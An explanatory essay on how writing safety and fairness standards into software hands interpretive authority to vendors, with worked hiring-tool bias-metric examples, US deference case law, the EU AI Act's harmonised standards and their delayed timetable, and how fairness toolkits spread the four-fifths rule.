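# Who Decides What a Safety Standard Means Once It Is Built into Software

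## What has to be decided before a written standard can run as software?

A safety standard is a written requirement, in a law, a technical standard or a company policy, that a system must meet to count as safe, fair or acceptable. Organisations apply many of these standards through deployment tooling, which is software that tests, filters, documents or approves a system when someone puts it into use and while it runs. Most safety standards rest on a consensus principle, a broadly worded commitment, such as fairness or safety, that people endorse while disagreeing about what it requires. Before a program can apply such a principle, somebody has to supply a definition, a numerical threshold, and an instruction for what to do when a system misses the threshold. Interpretive authority is the power to settle what a rule or principle requires in a particular case, and whoever supplies the definition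 and the threshold exercises some of it, often without noticing.

A vendor, the organisation that builds and supplies a tool (for money or free), has software that ranks job applicants. A deployer, the organisation that uses the tool on real people, here an employer, wants a built-in check that the ranking respects the principle "the hiring tool must not discriminate". Hardly anyone would object to the principle, but it leaves open several questions that the vendor's engineers must answer before they can write any of the check.

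The engineers first have to decide which concept of discrimination to use. Discrimination can mean treating two similar applicants differently, or it can mean that one group as a whole fares worse than another. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat these as conflicting understandings of fairness, since a tool can balance its results across groups and still wrong individuals within them. If the engineers choose the group meaning, they then need a construct, the specific definition they will work with. It could require that men and women reach the interview at similar rates, or that suitable men and women do, in which case somebody has to define "suitable". If they choose plain selection rates, an obvious measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

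Whom the check compares matters as much as the formula. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 22 of the women. The rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.73. If the check counts only applicants who met the job's minimum requirements, say 120 men and 40 women, including everyone the tool advanced, the rates become 50% and 55%. Women now have the higher rate, and the impact ratio for men is 0.91. Suppose also that a tool fails when the ratio is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a US enforcement rule of thumb from 1978 for spotting adverse impact in hiring. The same tool then fails if the check covers all applicants and passes if it covers only the qualified ones, though both calculations are correct. A check limited to qualified applicants cannot detect whether the minimum requirements themselves shut women out.

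Smaller decisions follow. The engineers need to know which applicants are women, and Jacobs and Wallach prefer that people report this themselves, because guessing it from other data is likely to cause harm. Someone has to decide whether, by default, the check looks at sex alone or at sex and race together, and whether it skips groups with very few applicants. Rounding can also change the result, since 0.796 fails a threshold of 0.8 but passes if the program rounds to two decimals. Someone also has to decide what happens when the check fails. The tool could stop the ranking, warn the recruiter, or just record the failure in a log. If nobody reads the log, the employer has a much weaker version of the principle than an employer whose tool stops the ranking.

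### Concept, construct and instrument

Social scientists have faced this problem for decades with words like "democracy" and "ideology". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply to the evaluation of AI systems a four-level framework that Adcock and Collier published in political science in 2001. The first level, the background concept, is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The second, the systematised concept, is one explicit definition drawn from that range. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call this definition the construct. (Jacobs and Wallach use "construct" more loosely, for the abstract idea itself, and speak of different "theoretical understandings" of it.) The third level, the measurement instrument, is the classifier, scoring rule or set of instructions to human labellers that produces numbers. Those numbers,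 the measurements, are the fourth. Operationalisation is the step from construct to instrument, which turns a definition into something a program can compute.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". A builder might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Adding up the counts of each pattern gives a score. That completes the construct, but the builder still has to decide who will do the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know how the words affect them, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest. Someone then has to choose the population of texts and how to sample from it, which determines how far the score generalises.

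Jacobs and Wallach show that even measuring a person's height takes assumptions. Someone has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for a wheelchair user. A designer of kitchen counters who decides this carelessly will build a kitchen that some people cannot use. Most people agree on the purpose of measuring height, but Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that it has several understandings, which vary by context and sometimes conflict.

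When people contest what a principle means, they need to know whether a dispute is about the construct or the instrument that measures it. A colleague who points out that the listed patterns leave out common slurs is objecting to the construct, while one who finds that the labellers keep missing the animal comparisons is objecting to the instrument. Better training for the labellers would fix only the second problem. Jacobs and Wallach argue that much of the technical dispute over fairness formulas is about constructs, and so about values, but is conducted in mathematics that the people most affected are least able to follow. A tool can therefore compute its construct accurately and still embody a definition that many supporters of the principle would reject.

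Wallach and colleagues note that builders also often revise the construct because of cost and feasibility. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, gives the example of a builder who wants to rank job applicants by "employee quality". The builder cannot measure this directly and might use average salary over the past three years instead. The tool's definition of a good employee would then reflect existing pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups. Jacobs concludes that such assumptions are governance decisions, both when they determine what happens inside a system and when they determine whether people may call it fair. The term "governance" seems justified here because the choice of salary as a measure determines who gets interviewed.

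The builder's freedom to define a standard's terms is limited. A vendor that defined non-discrimination as fast processing of applications would persuade no one. But the builder still has to choose among several definitions that informed people could defend, and the same tool can pass under one and fail under another.

### Why drafters leave the question open

The people who wrote the principle may have left out a definition partly because they might never have agreed on one. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that when a statute can bear several meanings, each drafter can vote for it with their preferred meaning in mind. Open wording also lets a law adapt to circumstances that nobody foresaw, but it makes the law harder to interpret and enforce later.

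Agreement of this sort varies in depth. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. A software builder can work with such a consensus if the parties agree on what the principles require, but will have trouble if they share only the wording. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) defends "incompletely theorized agreements" on AI policy, in which people who differ on the underlying theory agree on what to do. It recommends them as a stopgap when action is urgent and deeper agreement is far off, but warns that a sloppy one may settle on vague principles and never reach a particular policy. An agreement that "the hiring tool must not discriminate" risks stopping at such a principle.

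A precise rule, such as "an impact ratio below 0.8 fails", is predictable and easy to apply, but it will give bad results in cases its drafters did not foresee. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws a related contrast between outcome-based standards, which set a performance target and are open to gaming, and process-based standards, which prescribe steps such as an impact assessment and can become box-ticking. Builders who look for a threshold in technical standards may not find one. Schiff observes that international documents on robustness testing and bias assessment often don't set precise thresholds.

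Which form is better depends on who can fill the gaps. He and colleagues list the institutions that make vague law tolerable in the United States: agencies that issue detailed regulations, legislators who amend laws, and courts that follow precedent and can strike down a law too vague to guide conduct. A judge can wait for a real dispute, hear both sides, and decide that case, giving reasons that a higher court may review. A programmer has to decide all cases of that type before the first one arises, usually without publishing reasons.

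### What programmers do with an open question

Even a rule as simple as a speed limit can leave a lot undecided. The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which US researchers gave 52 programmers the speed data from one car's hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds, and whether to allow a margin, because the car drifted over the limit on hills even with cruise control set to it. Police officers had always settled these questions by using their discretion and by being present to enforce the limit only some of the time.

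In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied how teams turn deliberately open wording into software. They asked fifteen teams to build an advice tool from an extract of the US Bankruptcy Code. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Under the extract, bankruptcy cancels certain student debts only if repayment would cause "undue hardship". US courts interpret that phrase using two competing tests, both of which leave room for discretion.

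None of the nine computer science teams recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous. Six built tools that asked the user whether repayment would be an undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception, so its tool treated all student debt as impossible to cancel. The law students did see the ambiguity, but five of the six mixed teams resolved it against the debtor by making the test stricter, and the sixth sent users to a lawyer. Several of the five replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line because it is a number, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not poor. One law student said of the courts' looser wording that "we won't be able to code it". The participants were students who had at most five hours, and Escher and colleagues caution against extending the results to large firms with long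 development cycles.

Software can leave the question open by asking the user, but this hands a legal problem to the person least equipped for it. It can also refer the case to a human, which gives up some of the automation. A newer option is to give a language model the vague text and let it judge each case. He and colleagues point out that a model told to "minimize harm" may count only physical injury in one case and include emotional harm in the next. They found that rewriting ambiguous rules, or telling models how to interpret them, made a panel of models agree more often across 5,000 scenarios. That agreement is useful, but someone still has to choose how to rewrite the rule.

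### Errors, choices and two kinds of authority

Escher and colleagues found that computer scientists described distortions of the law as bugs, while law students described them as departures from legal practice. The difference matters because the remedies differ. If a programmer leaves out a branch of the lawyer's flowchart, testing against the flowchart will expose the programming error. Some teams misread settled law, believing that a person could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. Their code implemented the misreading correctly, so only someone who knows the law would catch it. With the poverty line, the team knew that the law was open and chose a reading. No test can show whether that program is right until somebody with the authority to decide has said what "undue hardship" should mean. A vendor's decision to compare only qualified applicants is also a choice.

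That kind of standing is formal interpretive authority, which comes from law. A court has it when it rules on a discrimination claim, and an agency has it when it issues a regulation under a statute. Practical interpretive authority comes from control of the tool. The vendor that set the comparison group has no legal power to say what discrimination means, and a judge who disagrees will prevail. Until a case reaches the judge, however, the vendor's reading governs every ranking the tool checks. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) states that code is always more specific and less flexible than the legal text it implements, so developers gain the power to embed their own interpretation. The paper is mainly about smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically. Under the "code is law" view of these contracts, the parties accept the code as final and any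 fault in it as part of the deal, which brings practical authority close to formal authority.

Inside an organisation, practical authority can end up with people who never sought it. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for statutes, describes how French agencies build legal software. Lawyers write a detailed specification that is supposed to spell out each interpretation, and programmers code from it, often without consulting the statute. Escher and colleagues saw a programmer rely on a law student's outline in a similar way. When the student reported that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer pointed to the outline and changed nothing. A deployer also has practical authority wherever the vendor lets it change the settings.

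Three other parties have a stake in the hiring tool: the auditor, who reports whether it meets the standard; the regulator, the public body that enforces the standard; and the affected person, here the applicant whom the tool scores. An auditor who receives only the figure 0.91 can confirm the arithmetic but miss the 140 applicants whom the vendor left out. For this reason, Wallach and colleagues argue for writing down the construct separately from the instrument, so that policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities can dispute the definition without reading the code. An applicant who reads "we compare only candidates who meet the minimum requirements" knows what to object to, but few would find the same decision in a line of code that filters a table.

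## Who has the legal right to interpret a standard, and why does the work reach vendors?

Under US law, courts have the final say on what a statute means unless Congress amends it. For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required judges to accept the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may not defer to an agency just because the wording is ambiguous.

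Agencies still have some power over interpretation. A judge can find an agency's reading persuasive, particularly if it draws on expertise or has stayed the same for years. Congress can also let an agency settle what a term means, either by telling it to define the term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". The court then decides how far that authority extends and checks that the agency stayed within it and reasoned properly.

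A different rule covers an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a veteran disputed how the Department of Veterans Affairs understood the word "relevant" in one of its rules. The Supreme Court kept the practice of deferring to agencies on such questions but narrowed it. Before deferring, a judge must try every ordinary tool of interpretation and still find the rule ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, and be more than a convenient argument for the lawsuit. *Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*. An agency's position is therefore strongest when Congress has authorised it to write detailed regulations and it has written them.

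The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lacks that authorisation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, lets it issue procedural regulations but not substantive ones. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the commission and other federal agencies issued in 1978. A court deciding a Title VII claim may give those guidelines weight but does not have to follow them. They have still been very influential. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, a Just Security essay on who fills the gaps in AI law, credits them with defining the technical content of Title VII, including how to measure pass rates by group and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance.

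### How a European standard acquires legal force

In the European Union, the Court of Justice has the final say on EU law, usually after a national court refers a question to it. Companies and regulators often need an answer sooner. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on how to apply it. *Companion legislation*, a guide by Austria's communications regulator RTR, explains that these guidelines do not bind the Court, but authorities must take them into account when imposing penalties. The Commission can also adopt delegated acts, which are binding and can change parts of the Act itself, such as the list of high-risk uses, which already includes employment.

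For technical detail, the Act relies mainly on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests. Following one gives a presumption of legal conformity once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, for standards on ten subjects, including dataset quality, human oversight and accuracy. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, several EU officials attend the committee's meetings but take no part in the drafting.

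CEN and CENELEC then publish the finished standard, but following it does not yet create a presumption of compliance. The Commission reviews the text and cites it in the Official Journal only if satisfied that it accurately reflects the Act. From then on, authorities presume that a system that conforms to the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, and an authority can still try to show that a system that follows the standard breaks the law.

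The presumption changes who has to justify a choice. Suppose a cited standard required providers (the AI Act's term for organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market, usually the vendors) to run bias checks on qualified applicants only. A vendor that followed the standard would not have to defend leaving out the other applicants, because an authority that wanted the check to cover everyone who applied would have to explain why following the standard was not enough.

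Private experts therefore write texts with legal consequences, and the Court of Justice has ruled on the legal status of those texts. *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose from a Dublin youth centre whose floors and ceilings cracked because the crushed stone beneath it contained pyrite. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, so the Court may interpret it even though a private body wrote it. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not govern the contract claim, so the Irish courts could decide under ordinary sales law whether the stone was of merchantable quality. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose hiring tool conformed to a standard under the AI Act might still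 lose a dispute with the employer that bought it.

The second ruling concerned access to standards. Standards bodies normally sell their standards, and when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, it refused on copyright grounds. The Court annulled that refusal in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v. Commission* (2024). In a later decision on standards for health care products, the European Commission (2024) said the Court had recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The ruling did not abolish the copyright in them, but it still helps anyone who wants to dispute a definition, which is hard to do without reading it.

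Outsiders have less access to the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained that the European Commission had done too little to make the work on AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman judged the Commission's review of finished standards to be meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to open up their procedures. The review matters because it is where a public institution accepts or rejects a private body's reading of the law.

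### Where the AI Act's standards stand

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission updated its request that June and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. The European Commission (2025) then proposed to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems and tie their start to the availability of standards. The postponement became law in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text, gives 27 July as the date the regulation entered into force. That was six days before the obligations for hiring tools and most other high-risk uses would have begun.

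The new timetable has fixed dates. The rules for listed uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. If the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without them unless legislators agree to another delay. As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" where no harmonised standard exists.

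One standard, EN 18286, has now completed the whole process. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites it. The other requested standards were still in development that month.

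For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the Commission had not even requested standards by October. It points their providers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but according to the European Parliament briefing, the code cannot give a presumption of conformity.

### Why a finished standard may still be general

*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that the remaining standards will close the gap. Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters, interviewed members of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards, and concluded that standards bodies are "playing it safe". To avoid hard value choices, they write at a high level, repeating the content of ethics charters without making it precise enough to apply. Gornet saw the same risk in the main standard planned for the AI Act, the "AI Trustworthiness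 framework", which might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. She last updated the thesis in March 2025, so this is a forecast about an unfinished text, though it fits Schiff's observation about missing thresholds in international documents.

The committee's reluctance is understandable. European product law has long used standards to spell out safety requirements for goods, but its technical specialists now have to deal with fundamental rights as well. Gornet found them confused by this and under pressure to deliver quickly. Large multinational companies also have a better chance to influence the result. They are over-represented in the standards organisations and can send teams of experts, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part.

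Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses. This seems right for bias checks. A standard for hiring could specify which applicants to compare, but it would be hard to be that specific in a standard that also had to cover border control and exam marking.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, take a more favourable view of private standard-setting. They argue that critics should compare it with government regulation as it really works, not with an unattainable ideal. They think standards bodies do better on that comparison because they draw on people close to the technology and can revise their work faster. They accept that industry may capture the process and that the resulting standards are not binding, though the second point is weaker in Europe, where Gornet finds that harmonised standards are often mandatory in practice. But Mueller and Yoo defend open processes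 with many kinds of participants, and their case does not easily extend to a single vendor that fills a gap alone. They do recognise that one company's design can become the standard simply because most of the market adopts it.

### When the provider's documents fill the gap

Just Security's essay argues that AI providers are already setting the standard by default. Some laws require a system to be accurate, fair or open to human oversight but leave another body to specify what this means. When that body is late, the provider still has to certify or document its system. It therefore writes the missing specification itself, since it knows the system best and has the most to gain from a specification it can work with. Some vendors go further and sell other companies software that maps the AI Act's articles to checks. The provider's documents then become the working meaning of the law, and the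 first courts and regulators to consider the question are likely to refer to them.

The essay describes a hypothetical government agency that uses AI to screen for fraud. No standard specifies what rate of false accusations is acceptable, how carefully a person must review each flagged case, or how accurate the system must be for different groups. The agency or its vendor answers these questions in internal documents. If the system later accuses innocent people, those documents will be central to any inquiry into compliance.

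Some of the open questions are hard for anyone to answer. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and it requires that people be able to oversee them. It leaves it to the standards to specify what a provider should do when people cannot effectively oversee the best-performing design. Just Security attributes the difficulty partly to a shortage of people who understand both law and engineering, underfunded standards bodies, and industry participants who have an interest in keeping specifications loose.

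Legislators can avoid this kind of delegation if they notice it early enough. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined "high-impact" systems in general terms and left the details to later regulations. Critics said they could not judge a law whose real requirements did not yet exist, and the bill died in 2025. Just Security considers the AI Act's delegation similar but harder to see, because it is in a law that has already passed.

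A provider's reading of a standard is formally only provisional, because a court or regulator can reject it at any time. US judges may not defer even to an expert agency merely because a statute is ambiguous, and a company with a stake in the answer has a much weaker claim to deference. In Europe, the Court of Justice can interpret even a standard that the Commission has approved. Just Security itself accepts that providers' readings may not survive review, and it cites no decided case in which a court measured an AI system against the provider's own documents.

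Its prediction also conflates two uses of those documents. A court will nearly always want them as evidence of what the company did, but it need not use them as the test of what the company should have done. A judge who is reluctant to do so can turn to the purpose of the statute, earlier cases, expert witnesses and official guidance. Some judges may still use the documents as the test, and US courts have at times deferred to employers' own compliance practices.

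The reply is less convincing about the period before any ruling, which may be long. Somebody has to bring a case, and an applicant whom the software ranked low may never learn that the vendor chose the comparison group. Outside scrutiny before a hiring tool goes on sale will also be limited, because the AI Act generally lets providers assess their own conformity. The postponement adds to the delay, because European authorities cannot enforce the high-risk rules on hiring until December 2027, and court rulings interpreting them will come later still. Existing equality and data protection law applies in the meantime. A ruling may compensate the person who sued, but the applicants the tool has already scored will not be ranked again.

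Just Security judges a rule by whether a regulator can use it to assess a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. EN 18286 probably passes this test on questions of organisation, since a regulator can compare a vendor's quality procedures with the standard's requirements. But a regulator who needs to know which applicants a bias check should compare, or what ratio counts as a failure, is still likely to find only the vendor's answer.

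## What does a tool decide when it picks a bias metric?

A vendor that has to answer those questions alone will usually use a bias metric, a formula that compares how a system treats different groups of people. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) reports that AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit from IBM, offers more than 70 of these metrics. Most of the widely used ones compare selection rates, error rates or precision.

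Selection-rate parity, also known as demographic parity, holds when every group has the same selection rate:

*selection rate = accepted applicants ÷ all applicants*

The four-fifths rule is a looser version, since it tolerates a gap as long as the impact ratio is at least 0.8.

Equal error rates hold when the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. A hiring tool can reject a qualified applicant or accept an unqualified one, so the check needs two figures:

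*true positive rate = qualified applicants accepted ÷ all qualified applicants*

*false positive rate = unqualified applicants accepted ÷ all unqualified applicants*

Some tools compare only the first, a criterion that researchers call equal opportunity. Equal precision, finally, concerns the people the tool accepted, and holds when the same share of them is qualified in every group:

*precision = qualified applicants accepted ÷ all accepted applicants*

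Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Fifty of the group A applicants and 20 of the group B applicants are qualified. A hiring tool accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
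| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

A vendor that compared error rates would report no difference between the groups. A vendor that used the four-fifths rule would report an impact ratio of 0.64, which clearly fails. A third vendor that compared precision would warn the employer that half the people accepted from group B are unqualified, compared with a fifth of those from group A.

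People in different positions have reason to care about different rows of that table. A qualified applicant from group B has the same chance as a qualified applicant from group A, and may think that is what fairness means. Someone who sees that few people from group B get an interview will look at the selection rate. Precision matters to the employer and to the successful applicants from group B, whom interviewers may learn to doubt.

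The vendor can improve one of these figures only by changing others. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, the tool could accept 40 people from group B, but at least 20 of them would be unqualified. It could instead accept 40 people from group A, down from 50, which would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8 without helping anyone in group B. To raise precision in group B to 80% while still accepting its 16 qualified applicants, the tool could accept only four unqualified ones. The impact ratio would then drop to 0.40, and an unqualified applicant from group A would be four times as likely to be accepted as one from group B.

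### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict comes from the base rate, the share of each group that is qualified. A line of algebra shows how it enters the selection rate:

*selection rate = false positive rate + base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate)*

The selection rate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 50%, for group A and 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 32%, for group B. If the groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when the expression in brackets is zero. The tool would then be useless for choosing between qualified and unqualified applicants, because it would accept both equally often.

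The better-known results concern precision, and they grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the score's error rates and found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had marked Black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people. The vendor, Northpointe, replied with a comparison closer to precision, saying that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

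Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why both could be right. The definitions above imply that

*false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate*

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, the first bracket differs between them and the second does not. The true positive rates and the false positive rates therefore cannot both match unless the tool's precision is perfect or it accepts no qualified applicants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores on a scale. They required calibration, which means that among people with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out positive in each group. They also required that the people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups,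 and likewise the people who turn out negative. A score can meet all these conditions only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. If the conditions are relaxed slightly, the base rates must still be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

These impossibility theorems do not rule out every combination of metrics. The version of the tool that accepted 16 qualified and four unqualified people from group B had equal true positive rates and equal precision, and only the false positive rates differed. The gaps can also be small when base rates are close. Above all, the theorems give no reason to prefer one metric to another. A vendor can cite them to explain why its tool fails some metric, but not to justify its choice of which one.

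The theorems also take the base rate as given, although somebody had to measure it. Suppose that 50 people in group B could do the job, but the employer defined "qualified" by the ratings of past managers, who recognised only 20 of them. If the tool treats the other 30 like everyone else labelled unqualified, it accepts six of them. Its real true positive rate in group B is then 22 out of 50, or 44%, against 80% in group A. The check would still show 80% for both groups, because it uses the managers' ratings as the truth. Jacobs and Wallach describe this problem with constructs, and switching to another error-rate formula will not fix it. Comparing selection rates avoids the problem because it requires no judgement about who is qualified, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a gap reflects the demands of the job.

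### How a rule of thumb became a definition

Selection rates have the longest legal history of these measures. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The US Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited them even without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact.

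Under the law as Congress amended it in 1991, a worker bringing this kind of claim must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have reduced the disparity.

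The four-fifths rule applies only loosely, and only to the first stage. In the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the federal agencies stated that they would "generally" regard an impact ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. However, a smaller gap could count if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers.

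*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) argues that in court the ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient. Judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could have produced a gap. The two tests can give different results. The hiring tool in the first section, which advanced 60 of 200 men and 22 of 100 women, fails the four-fifths rule. But if men and women had equal chances, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven, which is not significant by the usual standard of one in twenty.

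Significance tests also have a weakness, because their results depend heavily on sample size. With 50,000 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 50% and 49% would differ significantly, though few people would call the tool discriminatory on that ground alone. A court can consider both kinds of evidence. It also has to choose the comparison population. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, a court might compare the number of women firefighters in Brooklyn with the population of the borough or of the whole city.

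Most of this disappeared when computer scientists turned the rule into a formula. Watkins and colleagues trace the change to *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a 2015 paper by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues that defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less in a dataset. Watkins and colleagues reconstruct the steps from the agencies' wording to that definition. The first removes the agencies from the rule, so a ratio they would generally treat as *evidence* of disparate impact now *defines* it. The next extends the rule from employment to any decision with a good and a bad outcome.

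The definition then replaces "any race, sex, or ethnic group" with an attribute that has only two values, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects half of the majority group, half of the 200 applicants from a second group, and 35 of the 100 applicants from a third. The third group's ratio is 0.70, which fails. If the vendor merges the second and third groups into one "minority" category, the combined selection rate is 45% and the ratio is 0.90, which passes.

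Another step changes the group in the denominator from the one with the highest selection rate to the majority. If a tool selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the 1978 rule divides 40 by 60 and flags the resulting ratio of 0.67, while the 2015 formula divides 60 by 40 and does not flag the resulting 1.5. Finally, someone applies the formula to a dataset, and whoever is in it becomes the comparison population, which the parties would have argued over in court.

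The majority problem is easy to fix. Watkins and colleagues show that a tool can divide every group's rate by the highest rate and report the smallest result. But they don't think this fix justifies the name "disparate impact", and they ask computer scientists to stop using it for any such ratio.

### Which outcome the tool counts

Someone also has to decide which outcome a formula of this kind treats as favourable. If a tool selects 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92 and the tool passes. But the same decisions give rejection rates of 2% and 10%, so people in the second group are five times as likely to be turned away.

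The opposite can happen when a tool selects very few people. If it selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, the impact ratio is 0.5 and the tool fails, although the rejection rates, 98% and 99%, are almost the same. A threshold of 0.8 therefore allows an eight-point gap in one case and rejects a one-point gap in the other. That might be defensible for a scarce and valuable job, where a doubled chance of success matters a great deal. It makes little sense for software that screens benefit claims for fraud, where nearly everyone passes and the harm falls on the few people it flags. A vendor that applied the hiring formula to such software, and counted "not flagged" as selection, could pass a tool that flagged one group five times as often as another.

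Being selected is not always a benefit, even in hiring. Watkins and colleagues mention exploitative work and, outside employment, bail granted to people who cannot afford it. The agencies that wrote the 1978 rule did not have to consider such cases because they were writing only about employment and assumed that people wanted the jobs.

### What the toolkits shipped

By 2022 the ratio had spread through software that anyone could install. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven toolkits, four of them free and open to inspection, and recorded the name each used for the ratio and whether it suggested an 80% threshold. The download figures date from 16 February 2022.

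| Toolkit | Name for the ratio | Suggested 80%? | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | Selection rate ratio | No | 391,898 |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | Disparate impact ratio | Yes | 178,736 |
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes | 83,750 |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 4/5 test | Yes | 21,159 |
| Einstein (Salesforce) | Disparate impact | Yes | not available |
| Mortgage Fairness Monitor (Fairplay) | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | not available |
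| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | not available |

Some toolkits applied the threshold well outside hiring. Aequitas's developers applied a band of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, including false positive rates, and their documentation told users that a system within the band would pass the audit. A tutorial for AI Fairness 360 used the equivalent of the 80% threshold on medical spending data. The documentation for Audit-AI described 0.80 as a legal requirement enforced by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was wrong even for hiring, and recommended it for other fields. One H2O.ai paper cautioned that the threshold might not suit other measures, but an H2O.ai blog post introduced the rule straight after a sentence about discrimination in housing and public policy generally.

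Fairlearn's developers were more careful. They used a neutral name, suggested no threshold, and warned users about the risks of moving a measure from one setting to another. But Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn without success, consulted AI Fairness 360 instead, and used 80%. Fairlearn's developers had left the decision to the user, as a cautious vendor arguably should, but the user still needed a number. The decision therefore passed to the developers of AI Fairness 360, who knew nothing about the case.

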